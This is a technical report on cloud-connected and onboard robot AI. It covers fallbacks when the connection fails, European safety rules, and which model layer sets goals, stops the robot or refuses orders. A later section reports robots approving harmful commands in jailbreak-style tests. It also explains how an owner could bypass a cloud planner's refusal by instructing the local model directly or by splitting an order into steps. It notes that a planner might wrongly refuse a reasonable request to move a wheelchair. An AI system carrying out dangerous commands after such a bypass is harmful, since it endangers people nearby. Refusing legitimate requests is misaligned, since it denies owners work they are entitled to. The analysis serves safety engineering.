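The local models ran on a Mac during these trials. Measured separately on a Jetson Orin Nano, which costs about $250, the two models took 21 milliseconds and used 0.12 joules to produce a chunk. GR00T took 289 milliseconds and used 40 joules on a workstation processor, not counting network delay. The local models are therefore small enough to run on a cheap robot that could not run a large VLA.

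### One server call per task

Cao and colleagues also set ρ to 1, so that the robot called the server only for the first chunk of each task. This is the closest either study comes to testing a robot offline. With GR00T as the server model supplying only the first 16 movements, LIBERO success fell from 93.2 percent to 78.2 percent with one local model and to 81.0 percent with two. The robot failed about three times as often in both cases.

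That is a surprisingly good result for such a small model, but it had been trained on these tasks. Cao and colleagues trained a separate local model for each group of ten tasks, using successful runs from up to 100 attempts by GR00T at each task. Only the starting arrangements were new in the test. Small errors also accumulate when a job has several parts. In the test with five instructions in a row, replacing more server calls reduced success most on the longest sequences.

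Neither study tests a connection that fails partway through a task and never returns. In CloudEdgeVLA's simulated tests, the features were never more than 40 steps old, and newer ones always followed. Peng and colleagues warn that a long disconnection can make even the goal out of date, and that a robot would need a separate local fallback. VLA-ULAP's scheduler decides in advance when to call the server, so a robot that got no reply would need another rule for what to do next.

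Neither team tested its system in a home. The real-world trials used robot arms at fixed workstations with a toy bear, a ball and a glue stick. The simulated kitchens had more varied layouts and unfamiliar objects, but even the server model alone failed there about a third of the time.

A new instruction would be harder to handle offline than an old one. VLA-ULAP's local model identifies a task by a code from its training or by stored features of the instruction. The robot would need an onboard language model to produce those features for an unfamiliar sentence, and the local model might still lack the skill to carry it out. In CloudEdgeVLA, the instruction goes only to the server. If the owner says "leave the cup and take the plate" after the connection drops, those words can't reach the action head, so they can't change what the arm does.

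## What the robot does when the connection is cut

Every delay experiment described so far relied on the server replying eventually. If a router loses power or a robot walks out of range, replies stop, and the robot has to act on what it already has. What it does over the next few minutes depends mostly on its designers' choices, starting with how it detects that the link has failed.

### Detecting the cut

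A robot can't tell from silence alone that its connection has failed, because ordinary messages have gaps between them. Chiam and colleagues argue that a robot relying on remote computing needs latency watchdogs, heartbeat timeouts and limits on how old remote actions can be.

A heartbeat is a short message that the server sends at fixed intervals. Each one restarts a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the robot treats the link as lost and begins its fallback. If heartbeats come every 100 milliseconds and the robot reacts after three fail to arrive, it detects a cut 200 to 300 milliseconds after it happens. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 10 to 15 centimetres in that time.

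A shorter timeout would reduce this distance but cause more false alarms. If one heartbeat in 100 goes missing at random, a robot that stops after two missing in a row will stop unnecessarily more than 80 times a day. If it waits for three, this happens about once a day. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a robot switches access points, so the true numbers would be higher.

A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. The model may have crashed while another program on the same server keeps sending heartbeats. A latency watchdog can catch this because it times the model's replies. A staleness limit checks the age of the image each reply is based on. The robot can number its images and record when it took them, and the server can return the number with each reply. The robot then calculates the age from its own clock, so its clock doesn't have to match the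 server's.

The staleness limit also helps when the link comes back. Replies that were stuck in the network may arrive all at once, and some may contain movements computed from images taken before the cut. If the hand has moved 40 centimetres since then, following those movements could jerk it back towards its old position.

### A goal with no expiry date

A system that never waits for the server has the greatest need for a time limit on the data it receives. In CloudEdgeVLA, the split system from Peng and colleagues, the robot acts on the newest features it has received, and the published operating procedure has no step that checks their age or deletes them. Unless a developer adds a time limit, a robot that loses its link will keep pursuing the last goal it received.

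If the link fails at step T, when the stored features are already k steps old, their staleness at a later step t is

s(t) = k + (t − T)

At 20 steps a second, features that are 10 steps old when the connection is cut will be 50 steps old after two seconds, 610 after half a minute and 12,010 after ten minutes. Peng and colleagues tested delays of up to 40 steps, so their results can't be used to predict what the arm would do after half a minute.

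Training for delay may also make an outage harder for people to spot. A robot whose model handles old features badly will start making visible mistakes within seconds, while one running CloudEdgeVLA would probably keep moving smoothly for some time. That is useful while the goal still makes sense, but it may not if, for example, the robot is putting a pan on the left burner and someone has just left a plastic bowl there. The robot's small vision network may help the arm avoid the bowl, but the large model that could recognise the bowl as a reason to change the plan is on the disconnected server.

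The same problem can arise when goals are given in words. A local VLA keeps its latest instruction until a new one replaces it, so after putting the pan down, it might try to put the pan down again. The problem can arise even without a network. Helix's fast layer reads the newest vector from shared memory, and if the slow layer crashed, an old vector could stay there indefinitely.

The simplest remedy is to start the fallback when s passes a fixed maximum. A gentler version slows the robot first:

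v = v_max × (s₂ − s) / (s₂ − s₁), for s between s₁ and s₂

The robot moves at full speed while s, the age of the server's last goal, is below s₁. It slows down as s rises from s₁ to s₂, and stops when s reaches s₂. With limits of one and three seconds, a robot that normally walks at half a metre per second would slow to a quarter of a metre per second when its goal was two seconds old. A brief interruption would then delay the task slightly instead of ending it. The limits can be longer for a goal such as "carry the pan to the counter" than for one that includes the position of something that moves. In both cases, the time limit lets the onboard software stop following the server's last goal.

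### Choosing a fallback

The simplest fallback is to finish the current action chunk. The movements are already onboard, and completing them may be safer than stopping halfway, for example when a hand is lowering a glass onto a shelf. But the chunk may be out of date, and it may end at an awkward point. Chiam and colleagues write that a robot that runs out of instructions "stalls mid-motion". The motors can hold the last position if the model outputs positions, but if it outputs velocities, the controller has to set them to zero or the arm will keep moving at its last speed.

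A robot can hold still without running a model, although a raised arm usually needs power to stay up. Holding still works well over an empty table but badly over a lit burner or in a doorway that people need to use.

Putting the object down ends the risk of dropping it, but the robot must first find a suitable place, such as a clear, heatproof surface for a hot pan. An onboard VLA may be able to do this. For a robot without one, the server could send a backup plan before the robot lifts anything, such as a recorded movement that returns the pan to the burner. That plan won't work if the robot has since walked away from the burner or someone has put another pan there.

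A robot can retreat by replaying its recorded joint positions in reverse, starting with the most recent. It doesn't need a model for this, and the space it moves back into was empty a moment ago. A person may have stepped into that space since, so the robot still needs a sensor that can stop it. Reversing also doesn't work for every movement. For example, a robot that has poured oil into a pan can't undo that by moving its arm backwards.

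Switching to a smaller local model is the only option here that might finish the task. The local model in VLA-ULAP, from Cao and colleagues, is a candidate because it needs nothing from the server's VLA. Its inputs include the robot's recent movements, whichever model produced them, which should help it continue a movement that the server started. However, when the server supplied only the first chunk of each task, even a pair of these models failed in about a fifth of simulated attempts. That failure rate might be acceptable when the robot is handling a glue stick, but not when it is handling hot oil. A larger local VLA could do better, but every robot would have to carry a computer able to run it, which would give up much of the saving from using a server.

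A robot can also use several of these fallbacks in turn. It might slow down during the rest of the chunk, hold still for a few seconds in case the link returns, and then put the object down.

### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers distinguish three categories of robot stop. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, category 1 stops the robot and then cuts power, and category 2 stops it and leaves the power on. Category 0 is often safe for an arm on a workbench if its joints have brakes that lock when the power goes off.

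A legged robot needs power to stay upright. By the earlier rigid-stick calculation, a humanoid that is leaning one degree when its balance control stops will pass 30 degrees about 1.3 seconds later. A real robot could fall sooner because its knees can buckle. The robot can keep balancing without the network if its balance control runs onboard and the fallback leaves the motors on. A fallback that stops the robot by cutting motor power could make it fall.

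A robot carrying an object may also drop it if the gripper loses power. Some grippers hold an object with a spring or a locking mechanism, while others need a motor to keep pressing.

Even with the power on, a sudden stop can spill a hot liquid. While a pan slows down at a steady rate a, the surface of the liquid tilts by an angle φ, where

tan φ = a/g

A robot carrying a pan of oil at half a metre per second and slowing at 2 metres per second squared stops within about 6 centimetres, but the oil's surface tilts by 11.5 degrees. In a pan 24 centimetres wide, the oil rises about 2.4 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. If the robot slows at 0.5 metres per second squared, the oil rises only 0.6 centimetres, but the robot needs 25 centimetres to stop.

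If the connection is cut while a robot is carrying a pan of oil, a gentle stop is better in an empty kitchen, but a sudden one may be better if a person is 20 centimetres ahead. A safety controller has no information about the oil, so the slow layer could send it a maximum deceleration along with the instruction to carry the pan. The robot would then still have the right limit if the link failed.

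### A hot pan, from a tenth of a second to ten minutes

Suppose a humanoid is carrying a pan of hot oil to a counter three metres away, at half a metre per second, when the router fails. The table compares three designs in this situation. In the third, each action chunk covers 1.6 seconds, as in Chiam and colleagues' test of DreamZero. Entries marked "documented" are based on what a developer or analyst has published about such a design, and those marked "inferred" follow from how the design works. The table does not report a test in which someone cut the connection.

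| Time after the cut | Both layers onboard | Cloud planner, local VLA | Whole policy on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Documented for Helix: neither layer needs a server. Inferred: the robot keeps walking | Documented for On-Device 2: the VLA works offline. Inferred: the robot keeps walking | Inferred: the robot follows the rest of its last chunk, at most 1.5 s |
| 2 s | Inferred: it is a metre closer to the counter | Inferred: it is a metre closer, but no planner is checking the scene | Documented: a robot without a new chunk stalls after 1.6 s. Inferred: it stays upright if balance control runs onboard |
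| 30 s | Inferred: the pan is on the counter and the next step has begun | Inferred: the pan is probably on the counter, and the VLA waits or repeats its last step | Inferred: the robot is still holding the pan, unless it has a fallback for putting it down |
| 10 min | Inferred: it continues with work it already has instructions for | Inferred: without a time limit, the last instruction is still in force | Inferred: without a fallback, it is still holding the pan |

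In the first two seconds, the server-run robot is in the most danger. If a full chunk has just arrived when the link fails, the robot can walk another 80 centimetres before its movements run out. With the heartbeat timeout described above, it could start slowing after 0.3 seconds. Braking gently at 0.5 metres per second squared, it would stop 1.3 seconds after the link fails, having walked 40 centimetres. But if only a tenth of a second of the chunk is left when the link fails, the robot runs out of movements before the timeout. It therefore needs an onboard routine that can stop it smoothly from any point in a chunk.

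The robot with a cloud planner looks normal at first, but if the planner was responsible for semantic safety, the robot can no longer recognise that a toddler reaching for the pan handle is in danger from hot oil. It may be safer for this robot to put the pan down soon after the cut than to continue with an instruction that still appears correct.

After ten minutes, the server-run robot's arm is probably a bigger concern than its battery. A robot drawing 450 watts uses 75 watt-hours in that time, about 3 percent of Figure 02's battery. But holding a two-kilogram pan level half a metre from the shoulder takes about 10 newton-metres of torque from the shoulder motor. An electric motor heats up while producing torque, even if nothing moves, and if it overheats and shuts down, the arm may drop. A person should be able to take the pan safely before then, which could require a manual release on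 the gripper.

The robot with both layers onboard is least affected by a lost connection, but only if no other essential function, such as speech recognition, uses the network. A physical stop button would work with or without the network.

A maker could test this by filling the pan with cold water and cutting the connection at random moments while the robot reaches, lifts, walks and puts the pan down. The test should include reconnection, since delayed replies can also cause sudden movements. Ten trials without a spill would prove little, because the true spill rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a spill.

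### What the law will require in Europe

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires that a machine not create a hazardous situation when it loses or regains its network connection. The machine must not start unexpectedly, must still be able to stop, and must not drop or throw anything it holds. A gripper that opened when the link failed would break this rule. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the fallback and the length of any timeout.

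Shops can keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the older directive before that date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, confirms that the January date still applies after the EU changed its AI rules in July. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules.

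The regulation also requires a version of the heartbeat timeout for remote-controlled machinery, which must stop automatically if it detects "no validation signal" within a specified time. However, the regulation defines a driver as a person, so this clause may not cover a robot that takes its commands from a model in a data centre. Such a robot seems closer to what the regulation calls autonomous mobile machinery, whose control system must perform the safety functions by itself. The general rule on lost connections applies in either case.

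Another clause could require a robot to stop even when its models can keep running. Some autonomous mobile machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor the machine remotely and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. If that function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. On a plain reading, a factory humanoid with both layers onboard would have to stop, without dropping what it was carrying, if the cut disconnected its supervisor.

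The regulation requires a machine to cut the energy supply to the motors concerned after a normal stop. An operational stop can leave the power on, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the stopped condition. An emergency stop must be as quick as possible without creating additional risks, and can trigger protective movements where necessary. These clauses don't apply to a machine's travel, which has separate braking requirements, so they apparently don't require a walking robot to cut power to its legs.

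### Standards for factories, homes and balancing robots

Technical standards give manufacturers more detailed requirements. They are voluntary, but customers and regulators often ask for them. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots. It has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops, and for holding position, loss of power and safety communications. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public.

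A protective stop halts a robot to keep people safe, typically when a sensor detects someone too close. The European edition from ISO (2025) links protective stops to the legal requirement for an operational stop, which can leave the motors powered. In a normal stop, the robot should halt safely, for example without dropping its load, according to the compliance consultancy IBF Solutions.

Robots in homes, shops and hotels come under a different standard, ISO 13482. In June 2026 the 2014 edition was still in force, and a final draft of its replacement was awaiting approval. An earlier draft (ISO, 2024) covers power failure, stopping, and instability while carrying a load. Its clause on connection and disconnection is in the chapter on user interfaces, alongside clauses on wireless command devices, so it probably concerns a person's controller more than the link to a model on a server.

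None of these standards fully covers factory robots that have to balance. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. Carole Franklin directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group. She identified falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the new standard has to address, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

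The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft in June 2026, and Franklin expected publication in about May 2028. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft excludes household robots and hazards from inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. A restaurant kitchen might count as an industrial environment under the draft because it is a workplace closed to the public, but the exclusion for dangerous loads might still apply to a pan of hot oil.

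## Which layer decides what the robot does

Deciding what a robot does involves at least five powers, which can be split between layers: setting the goal, choosing the movement, refusing an order, stopping, and sending the final command to the motors. For example, if a robot sets a hot pan down on a plastic bowl, the slow layer may have set the wrong goal, the fast layer may have repeated a familiar movement that didn't suit the goal, or a stop message may have arrived too late.

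### Five powers and how to test them

An engineer can test how a layer affects the robot by silencing the layer or replacing it with another. Silencing it shows whether the robot needs the layer, while replacing it shows whether the robot's behaviour depends on what the layer computes. The results can differ, as they would for a battery. The robot does nothing without one, but swapping one charged battery for another doesn't change which cup it picks up.

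| Power | Test | Helix | Gemini reasoning model with a VLA | Whole policy on a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Keep the scene and replace the slow layer's message | Slow layer | Reasoning model | Server |
| Choosing the movement | Keep the message and replace the fast layer | Fast layer | VLA | Server |
| Refusing | Give a harmful order with and without each layer | Not documented | Reasoning model | Server, if a model there checks orders |
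| Stopping | Silence each layer in mid-movement, then have it send a stop | Fast layer; effect of the slow layer's silence not documented | Reasoning model by message, VLA by silence | Server, by silence |
| Last to command the motors | Request more force than the limit and measure what the motors produce | Onboard motor control; System 0 in Helix 02 | Low-level controller | Onboard controller |

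Most of these entries follow from published descriptions of the designs, not from trials in which someone removed a layer. A single model on a server has no message between layers to replace, so the engineer has to change the instruction instead.

It is unclear where in Helix a refusal could happen. Only the slow layer receives the owner's words, so a refusal based on their meaning would have to start there. But that layer outputs only a latent vector, and Figure doesn't describe one that makes the fast layer do nothing. The two designs also differ in which layer can end a task. In Helix, the fast layer estimates how much of the task is complete, while in the Gemini pair the reasoning model determines whether a step is finished.

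A safety controller, the last component before the motors, can reduce the force of a grip or block a movement, but it can't make the robot pick up a different cup.

### Same fast layer, different goals

The argument for the slow layer is that one fast layer can serve many goals, so differences in outcome come from the goal. Figure showed this with two robots running identical weights, neither of which had a fixed role assigned in advance. One was told to hand a bag of cookies to the robot on its right, and the other was told to receive a bag and put it in a drawer. This was a demonstration, though, and each robot also saw the scene from its own side, so the instructions may not fully explain why they acted differently.

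Google DeepMind has come closer to a real replacement test. Hansen and Xu evaluated the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person operating the robot remotely. It coordinated tasks better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three cases, so the planner's quality matters whether a model or a person carries out the steps. But the comparison measured performance and does not show how often the VLA or the person departed from the planner's instructions.

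*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) reports a more direct experiment. The researchers used π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two VLAs in which a large vision-language part computes internal features and a smaller action part turns them into movements. While a simulated arm worked on one task, they replaced those features, every time the model ran, with features computed from another task's instruction and first image. They tried 50 pairs of tasks, four times each.

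With the substituted features, π0.5's arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, and GR00T's in 121. This never happened in the control runs, which kept the original features. The arm completed its original task in all 200 control runs and in none of the runs with substituted features. Neither model completed the other task. One reason may be that the new features came from a single old image, so the action part no longer had a current view of the scene.

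The larger part's output could therefore redirect the arm in more than half of the runs and prevent the original task in all of them. This is strong evidence that the larger part controls the goal, but achieving a particular result also required information that the substituted message didn't contain.

### What a goal leaves open

A part can be necessary for movement without deciding what the robot does. The simplest argument for the fast layer is that a goal produces no movement without it, but this is also true of the battery, which doesn't choose the robot's actions.

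A better argument is that the goal leaves much undecided. A robot told to "take the pan to the counter" could pass a child at a distance of ten centimetres or a metre. In a design like Helix, the fast layer determines the path, speed and grip. These choices can matter more to the people in the room than whether the pan ends up on the counter or the stove. When a water bottle slipped during Google DeepMind's packing test, the VLA switched to the robot's other hand without a new plan from the reasoning model.

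The fast layer would have even more control over what the robot does if it could carry out a familiar task instead of the one it was given. Researchers have tested this by changing the instruction and checking whether the robot's movement also changes.

### Changed instructions, familiar movements

Many of these tests start from LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks used in the delay experiments. LIBERO is weak for this purpose because it tests models on the same tasks they were trained on, with the objects moved only slightly, so a model can score well by repeating what it has learned.

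*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open VLAs while varying seven features of the tasks, including the camera position, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest drop of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1 to 81.5 percent with reworded instructions, but to 37.2 percent when the arm started in a different pose.

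A small drop could mean that a model understands many ways of phrasing a request, or that it barely uses the words. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction. Its success rate barely changed on a group of tasks that involve different objects, and fell sharply only on the long tasks. They then changed requests such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the original object.

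CloudEdgeVLA, which builds on OpenVLA-OFT, has a 96 percent success rate on LIBERO. This shows that the system can do the tasks, but not that the server's interpretation of the instruction determined which task the arm did. Showing that would require a test with changed instructions.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found similar behaviour in OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. All had scored above 90 percent on the standard tasks, but they nearly always failed when the researchers changed the objects' positions or the task itself. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded 38 percent of the time on one group of tasks with changed positions. When the instruction was a meaningless string such as "xxx", the arm still fetched the bottle of salad dressing. When the researchers removed the bottle, the gripper still closed at the spot where the bottle usually stood.

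The models could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both. A planner could help by sending the two steps separately, but not if the VLA makes the same movement regardless of the instruction.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes two patterns behind such failures. In one, the scene triggers a familiar task even if the instruction is missing or different. In the other, the instruction triggers a movement learned in training that may not suit the current scene.

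The first pattern can follow from ordinary training, as *APT* (2026) shows. Let H(ℓ | v) be the uncertainty that remains about the instruction ℓ once the image v is known. If L_v is the lowest average error a model can reach from images alone, and L_vℓ the lowest it can reach with images and instructions, then

0 ≤ L_v − L_vℓ ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where error means the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the demonstrated movement. Suppose that one kitchen scene appears with "clear the cup" in 99 recordings out of 100 and with "clear the plate" in the other. The remaining uncertainty is only about 0.08 bits, so reading the instruction can improve the model's predictions by 0.08 bits at most. If the two instructions were equally common, the limit would be a full bit. Training therefore gives the model little reason to use the words when the scene nearly always predicts them.

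The second pattern emerged when Chen and colleagues examined what π0.5's arm did in 381 runs with deliberately changed tasks.

| What the arm did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated the original task | 52% |
| Did another task from training | 15% |
| Combined familiar tasks | About 2% |
| Followed or nearly followed the change | 27% |
| Made no coherent movement | 4% |

A familiar movement could still be correct in some of these runs. Excluding those runs raised the share of familiar behaviour from 69 to 87 percent. Over the full set, GR00T did slightly worse than π0.5, with 73 percent familiar behaviour and 14 percent correct or nearly correct.

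The arm followed the target when the researchers moved it by 10 centimetres, so it was not simply replaying a fixed path. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm often reached for the object now in the target's usual place. In all nine runs that combined the two changes, it followed the wrong object to its new position. The system used a current image to correct the movement but still pursued the wrong goal, so a smooth reach towards a moving object is poor evidence that the robot has understood the request.

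Single words can have a similar effect. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which the word "red" could trigger a downward movement regardless of where the red target was.

High scores on LIBERO may not require much generalisation. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a system that finds recorded demonstrations resembling the current situation and reuses their movements. It succeeded 91.7 percent of the time without a trained policy. This may help explain why the tiny local models in VLA-ULAP did well on LIBERO after only one call to the server.

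Newer models cope better with changes, but the most common tests still don't show which layer controls the robot. One model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded on 80 percent of LIBERO-Plus's 10,030 variants without extra training, and on 84 percent of the variants with reworded instructions. But rewording an instruction doesn't change the correct movement, so a model can pass by repeating the same movement. To show that the instruction controls the movement, a test has to use a new instruction that requires a different movement.

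In π0.5, the wrong choice of task seems to arise in the slow layer, before the fast layer acts. Chen and colleagues took 45 runs in which the arm was given a changed instruction but did a different task it knew from training. They compared the features computed from the changed instruction with those for each of ten known tasks. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the task the arm did. In those runs, the slow layer had already passed on features for the wrong task, and the fast layer acted on them.

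These experiments are therefore more relevant to the Gemini design than to Helix. In the Gemini pair, the whole VLA acts as the fast layer, so if it turned "put down the pan" into another familiar movement, it would override the planner's goal. In Helix, the same mistake could begin inside the slow layer. The experiments did not include Google DeepMind's models or Helix, and their broader training may make the problem less common. Helix 2.5 might be more prone to it than the first version, because its separate policy for each chore is given little training in responding to different instructions.

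### Stopping by message and by silence

A layer can stop a robot by sending it a message, or by no longer sending messages that the robot needs in order to continue. In the second case, each message works as permission to move for a limited time. If d is the time a stop message takes to arrive, P the time for which each permission lasts, and b the braking time, then

t_message = d + b

t_silence ≤ P + b

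A robot that walks at half a metre per second and needs a quarter of a second to brake travels about 7.5 centimetres before it stops if a stop message takes 25 milliseconds to arrive. If the server instead stops the robot by not renewing a one-second permission, the robot may travel up to 56 centimetres. But a stop message can't arrive over a broken connection, while the permission expires without any message. The heartbeat timeouts described earlier rely on the absence of a signal for the same reason.

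A policy that runs wholly on a server can stop the robot by sending nothing, without any special design, because the robot moves only until its current action chunk runs out. In CloudEdgeVLA, the server can change the goal while the connection works, but the arm doesn't halt when the server stops sending. Two servers running the same model can therefore differ in whether they can stop the robot this way, depending on whether the robot waits for them.

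A local VLA can likewise keep following the Gemini planner's last step, so the planner relies mainly on messages to stop the robot. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume only when the area was clear. According to Parada, the model detects people and calls a safety function that stops the robot.

The timing of a connection failure therefore matters. If the link fails just before the stop call, the robot keeps moving towards the person unless something onboard intervenes. If it fails just after the call and restarting requires another message, the robot stays still.

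The planner must also recognise when to act. In Hansen and Xu's tests, ER 2 located events such as the moment to stop pouring coffee with 91.3 percent accuracy and a mean error of 0.96 seconds. At 40 millilitres a second, that error would mean pouring about 38 millilitres too much or too little, and network delay could increase the error. On a different test, in which the model had to assign each video frame to one of five stages of a task, it was right 57.4 percent of the time.

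Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner's model card, prohibits users from relying on the planner for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This restriction is consistent with the limits of a stop command sent over a network. The planner can give useful early warning, but a proximity sensor connected to the onboard safety controller should be able to stop the robot without the planner.

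A slow layer can gain more control if the robot waits for it. *VoLo* (2026) describes a planner that calls a VLA as one of several tools and holds the robot still when it needs to keep reasoning mid-task. While the VLA moves the arm, the planner checks progress about once every five seconds, so an entire grasp may happen between two checks. Hansen and Xu, by contrast, designed ER 2 to reason while the robot acts, which avoids pauses but leaves the fast layer following earlier instructions.

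### Where refusal sits

To refuse to put a can of flammable spray on a lit stove, a robot has to recognise what the can is and what the heat will do to it. A force limit wouldn't prevent the action, because placing the can on the burner takes very little force. In *Google's new robotics AI can run without the cloud*, a republished Ars Technica article, Parada says the reasoning model makes this judgement in the full Gemini Robotics system.

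Google DeepMind has built several tests for the reasoning part. *ASIMOV Benchmark v2* uses generated images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, and tests whether a model perceives the danger and triggers an intervention. In the same project, Google DeepMind trained models to reason explicitly about a particular robot's limits, as given in its system instructions. People can inspect the written record of this reasoning.

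ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada introduced with the second generation of Gemini Robotics, tests a reasoning model as the coordinator of a VLA. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it covers monitoring the surroundings and enforcing safety constraints. This is closer to a robot's work than asking a chatbot whether an order is dangerous, because the reasoning model can refuse an order by not calling the VLA. The benchmark does not test what the VLA would do if the same order reached it by another route.

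ASIMOV-Jailbreak tests whether models resist disguised unsafe requests. Infobae reports Google DeepMind's scores as 99.5 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 82 percent for ER 2, while UA.News reports them as 98.8 and 73.5 percent.

Tests by others show that refusal can be uneven. Euronews' *AI powered robots are unsafe for personal use scientists warn* (2025) covers a study in which every language model tested approved a command for a robot to take away a user's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Those models are now old. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports more recent tests by the evaluation company Robocurve, in which robots crossed the company's accepted risk threshold 27 percent of the time, and 88 percent of the time when the testers blurred the camera images. Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد* reports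 that in Robocurve's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab a baby doll but did place a can on a burner's flame and a tool in a toaster.

A VLA that outputs only movements has fewer ways to refuse. On-Device 2 can't explain an objection or ask what the owner meant, because it doesn't produce text. In the model card, Google DeepMind treats this as a safety advantage, since the model can't write harmful content. A developer could train such a model to hold still after a dangerous instruction. But the card's safety measures are collision rates, quality of motion and robustness to unfamiliar conditions, and Google DeepMind recommends a separate reasoning model for semantic safety.

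The first On-Device model could control a robot's movements without a network, but the recommended check for harmful orders required a cloud service. In June 2025, Parada wrote that Google DeepMind handled semantic and content safety "using the Live API", an online interface for streaming data to and from Gemini. The Ars Technica article describes On-Device as "just a VLA" and reports that Google recommended that testers connect it to the same service.

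On-Device 2's card doesn't mention the Live API, so there is no published basis for saying that the model itself still relies on it. But developers access ER 2, Google DeepMind's current reasoning model, online, and it is integrated with the Live API. A developer who follows the card's advice using ER 2 will therefore still have semantic safety in the cloud. If the connection fails, the robot loses its planner. It also loses its ability to judge whether orders are harmful, unless the developer has installed another model to do this locally.

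To help avoid hazards, Gemini Robotics 2.5 reviews the robot's reasoning while the robot acts. Infobae reports that this raised safe task completion by 33 percent near obstacles and 43 percent near people in Google DeepMind's tests. Version 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so this protection also needs the connection. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another may cover. A robot that goes offline can lose all of its semantic safeguards.

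### When the owner gives the order

Suppose a robot has an onboard VLA and a planner in the cloud, and its owner tells it to put the spray can on the lit burner. While the connection works, the planner classifies the request as dangerous and doesn't call the VLA, so the arm stays still.

To find out which layer refused, an engineer could replace the can with a harmless dummy and repeat the order twice, once with the connection cut and the instruction given locally, and once with the planner online but the instruction sent straight to the VLA. If the arm places the can on the burner both times, the refusal came from the planner. If it still doesn't, the engineer should check whether it can put the can on an unlit burner, because the VLA may be unable to do the task.

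The second run matters because an owner who can send instructions directly to the VLA can bypass the planner. The planner's refusal can block an action only if every instruction must go through the planner, which may be the case on a locked-down robot but not on a developer's.

Breaking an order into small steps could have a similar effect. A planner that receives the whole job can connect "pick up the can" with "put it on the stove". A VLA that receives one step at a time has no plan to inspect. The burner may be in view at the second step, but the VLA will stop only if its training has linked that image with a reason not to move.

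A maker can prevent the offline robot from accepting new orders. The robot would then be safe from this request, but would also refuse to clear a cup from the table. A local vision-language model that checks each order is better if the robot has enough memory and processing power. The model could be less capable than the cloud planner and still recognise many obvious dangers, and it needn't be fast, because the robot can hold still until the check finishes.

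The planner may also refuse a reasonable request. An owner might want a wheelchair moved out of a doorway, but the planner might treat moving any mobility aid as dangerous because of cases like the one in the Euronews report. Disconnecting the planner would make the robot obey, but it would also remove the check on every other order. An onboard model that can ask whether anyone needs the chair would be more useful than having to choose between outright refusal and no refusal at all.

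### The company that trained both layers

All five powers may seem less important than the power to train the models. If one company trained the slow layer to set goals and the fast layer to carry them out, then perhaps the company decides what the robot does and the layers only apply its decisions.

Training affects how much an instruction controls what the robot does. Chen and colleagues retrained π0.5 on pairs of scenes in which the same instruction required different movements. In tests with objects in swapped positions, average success rose from 36 to 59 percent. On a real UR5e robot arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40, with 400 demonstrations for each version. The retraining changed what the robot could learn from the relation between the words and the scene, without adding another layer or moving a model to a different computer.

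More examples of the usual kind would not have had the same effect. As the original data increased from a quarter to the full set, success with swapped objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below normal. Different movements were not enough either, because the model needed visible differences that showed which movement was right. One early version reversed each scene from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent.

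But a trainer's authority differs from that of a layer in a running robot. The trained models will still choose between two cups if the company goes out of business, as long as the computers they need keep running. The company's employees decided in advance what data to use, but they haven't seen this table or the toddler beneath it. Training also produces unintended results. For example, π0.5 followed the wrong object when two positions were swapped, which Chen and colleagues did not want.

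More than one party often trains the models, also. Figure built the first Helix on an already trained open-weight model, and developers could adapt the first On-Device model with 50 to 100 demonstrations. A developer who teaches a VLA to put cans on a stove may strengthen a movement that the maker's planner would refuse to request. Attributing that behaviour to "the company" would hide the difference between the maker's training and the developer's.

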